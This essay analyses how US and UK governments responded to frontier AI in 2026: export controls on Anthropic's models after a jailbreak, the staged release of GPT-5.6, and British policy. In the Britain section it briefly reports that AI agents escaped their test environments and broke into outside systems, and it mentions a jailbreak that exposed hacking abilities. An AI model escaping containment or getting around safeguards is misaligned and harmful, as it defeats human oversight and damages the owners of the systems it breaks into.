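On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models. Axios reported that arguments among officials about how restrictive the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Officials could therefore see a model before any outside customer did. The pre-deployment testing that British ministers announced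 after Bletchley did not necessarily require access that early.

Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The order does not mention the companies' earlier commitments, and its classified test covers only hacking, one of several dangers on the 2023 list. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security, not AI safety more broadly.

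The order binds federal agencies, not developers. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government took two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Experts at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that gave users the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Officials gave this account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

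On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use one, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that lets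 the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as the reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

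Neither ground fitted well. The regulation applies to a set list of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The department had also advised, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that a customer who uses software over the internet without receiving the technology or source code is not receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign competitor can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the department does not treat sharing compiled software with a foreign national as an export merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued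 to overturn the order.

Officials gave Fox Business a second explanation, which comes closer to alleging a broken promise. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic disputed this account, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Nobody has published the expectations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had agreed to them or had only been told about them.

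Anthropic had a good case that it had kept its public commitments on testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It said the jailbreak had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but signatories of the White House commitments had promised only to have outsiders test their models, and a jailbreak does not breach that promise. Google, by contrast, gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public, and no government is known to have penalised Google.

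On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

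The promise to report malicious activity resembles a 2023 White House commitment in which companies agreed to share information with governments about attempts to defeat safeguards. But Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, while the Biden White House had attached no comparable consequence to its version.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI released it to only a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company shared the customers' names with the government,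 which gave feedback.

The government issued no legal order and publicly cited no broken promise. OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Before the launch, OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do.

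OpenAI also reported that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. The Seoul commitments therefore left OpenAI free to release Sol to everyone. Officials wanted more caution than the commitments required, and they had not published the standard they were applying.

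CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said the company had made many changes during the talks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

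### Control over who could use new models

In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use the most powerful AI models early. Until then, AI companies had chosen their own partners. Anthropic had given Mythos to cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar group called Daybreak. Under a new government programme, Gold Eagle, companies would need federal approval before adding a partner to a launch, according to Quartz (2026).

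This is the least certain of the American cases because the report relied on anonymous sources (Constantin mentions two). Quartz names no law behind the programme, no broken commitment and no official reason for the change, though the likely reason is the security concerns of June. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

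The official framework followed on 4 August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it leaves out open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

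### The argument over licensing

The administration says the United States does not license AI models. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the clause in Trump's order that rules out mandatory licensing.

Critics from different political camps argue that the result is a licensing regime in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created such a regime, though no single step did, and that Anthropic's treatment implicitly threatens every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about the executive order. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton business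 school, called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan worry that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

The White House's denial is formally correct, since OpenAI would not have broken any known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the critics have the better argument about how the system works in practice. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had shown that he could shut down a model three days after its launch, and Axios reported that he wanted to be sure the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A developer that had watched this happen would have been reckless to treat the request as optional. Fear was probably not OpenAI's only motive, though, since a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic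 withdrew its models.

### Britain after the summer's incidents

Over the summer, AI agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and broke into outside computer systems. One of these incidents prompted Chi Onwurah to write to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the letter, which is on the House of Commons website, she also asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release. No reply is publicly known.

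On 12 October, Narayan (2026) spoke at Imperial College London about the risks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves the government to decide what is necessary. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Britain therefore created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first.

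The comparison supports Narayan's case for expert public bodies such as AISI, but the Factory Act also gave its inspectors a legal right to enter mills, and AISI has no equivalent right.

AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He asked them to publish the letter the next day. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement.

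In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

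None of the steps announced between September and November had created a binding duty for AI developers by early December:

| Step | Status | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation "wherever necessary" | Statement of intent | None yet |
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Proposals to other countries | None yet |
| Openness about risks, with AISI offering independent evaluation | Request to companies | Voluntary |
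| New Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Announced | None directly |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services | In the Budget | More testing, if developers share their models |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers, not at models |

Once passed, the bill would legally require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would increase fines for those that fail to comply. A hospital's IT supplier would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not have to publish a model card or let AISI test a model.

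Two of Burnham's guardrails, openness about risks and outside checks, repeat what companies had largely promised already. The government's announcement does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments, or any company that had neglected them. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and, according to his office, pressed them on their research, the pace of progress and what governments should do. He may also have raised their companies' earlier promises, but the official account does not mention them.

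### How 2026 differed from the earlier shortfalls

The shortfalls of 2025 and the cases of 2026 differ on four points that could explain why governments treated them differently.

| | Late and missing documents, 2025 | American interventions, 2026 | British response, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger as officials saw it | Indirect: the public knew less about a model's risks | Direct: models that could find and exploit software flaws | Direct: agents had already broken into systems |
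| Publicity before officials acted | News reports, public scorecards and a letter from parliamentarians | Little about the specific problem | Wide coverage of the incidents |
| Legal basis | None needed to name a company; few powers to punish one | Contested export controls, then requests | None needed for requests and proposals |
| Cost to the government | Some friction with a developer | A lawsuit, a dispute among allies and doubts abroad | Small so far |

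Perceived danger is the explanation that best fits the American cases. Security officials worry more about a jailbreak of a model that can write attack code than about a late document. The document matters because it might reveal a danger, but its absence does not show that one exists. Google's late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed nothing dangerous yet, so officials who had ignored the delay could feel that ignoring it had done little harm.

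Publicity explains much less. Sixty parliamentarians accused Google in the press, and no minister publicly supported them. The American government acted against Anthropic after a private warning from another company, before the public knew of the jailbreak. In Britain publicity probably mattered more. Onwurah's letter described the incident as widely reported, and Narayan referred in his speech to "extraordinary predictions" that the public had heard from AI companies and their staff.

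The American cases also weaken two explanations for the earlier silence, that governments lacked legal powers and that the commitments were unclear. Lutnick stretched a 2018 export law to cover something new, and the White House limited GPT-5.6 without using any law. The August framework reportedly leaves "state-of-the-art" as undefined as the 2023 commitments left the "industry frontier", yet officials were willing to run a testing programme on that basis, so a government that wanted a missing safety report could have tolerated some ambiguity too.

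The administration was also willing to act at some political and economic risk. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting models undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that foreign governments and companies might conclude that they should not rely on American AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Members of Congress asked whether other developers would receive similar letters (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), and a Commerce official had to defend the lack of an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Asking xAI for its missing model card would have carried far less risk. Concern for growth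 and competition with China can therefore explain officials' silence in 2025 only if they also thought the missing documents barely mattered.

The US government does not seem to have lost access by confronting developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both joined the new framework within five weeks of the end of the export controls. American leverage may explain this better than developers' tolerance of criticism. Britain has much less leverage, as the White House's September request to withhold models from AISI showed.

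Britain, by contrast, restricted no model and publicly criticised no developer, although Prime Minister Burnham described the danger in stronger terms than Trump's officials had used about Fable. Britain had no law that could easily have stopped a release, and the main developers were in the United States. A lack of powers therefore explains Britain's response in 2026 better than it explains US inaction in 2025. It does not explain why Burnham left out the promises that companies had already made.

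One weakness of this test is that models became much more capable between 2025 and 2026, so the Trump administration may have been growing stricter about everything, including paperwork. Zhipu and Mistral still lacked full safety frameworks in mid-2026, and the administration is not known to have complained, which is some evidence against that explanation. However, the FTC's investigation of other developers may yet cover broken promises.

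The other weakness is that danger may not have been the only reason for the action against Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling it out. OpenAI had better relations with the administration but still received a request, which suggests that capability mattered as well. Anthropic, however, received an order, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference was due to the companies' relationships with the administration rather than their models.

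### Whether informal pressure is a sanction

Alternatively, governments may penalise companies that fall short, but do so privately, through phone calls, delayed launches and unspoken threats, which a count of fines and public rebukes would miss. The Center for American Progress partly supports this reading when it argues that if the government punishes companies for refusing its requests, a programme is voluntary in name only.

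Pressure of this kind can be costly. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use, and OpenAI had to delay a general release by 13 days. But officials restricted OpenAI's release as a precaution because of what the model could do, not as a sanction for a shortfall. The company had shown them the model and stayed within its own safety framework.

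The Anthropic case is harder to classify. If the company had privately agreed before the launch to fix any problem that officials raised, and then dismissed their concerns, the export controls would be a severe sanction for breaking a voluntary promise. The official quoted by Fox Business implied something like this. The evidence is thin, though, because the official spoke of expectations rather than an agreement, Anthropic's side disputes the facts, and Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as the reason in his letter. Even on the official's account, Anthropic's offence was responding slowly to a private request, not breaking the public promises it made in 2023 and 2024.

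The events of June also make it more plausible that officials had applied quiet pressure earlier. The public learned about the request to OpenAI because it changed a major launch and someone leaked it. If officials had called Google in April 2025 about a late model card, the call could easily have stayed secret, and Google did publish the card within 22 days. But private pressure on Zhipu to publish a safety framework, if there was any, did not work.
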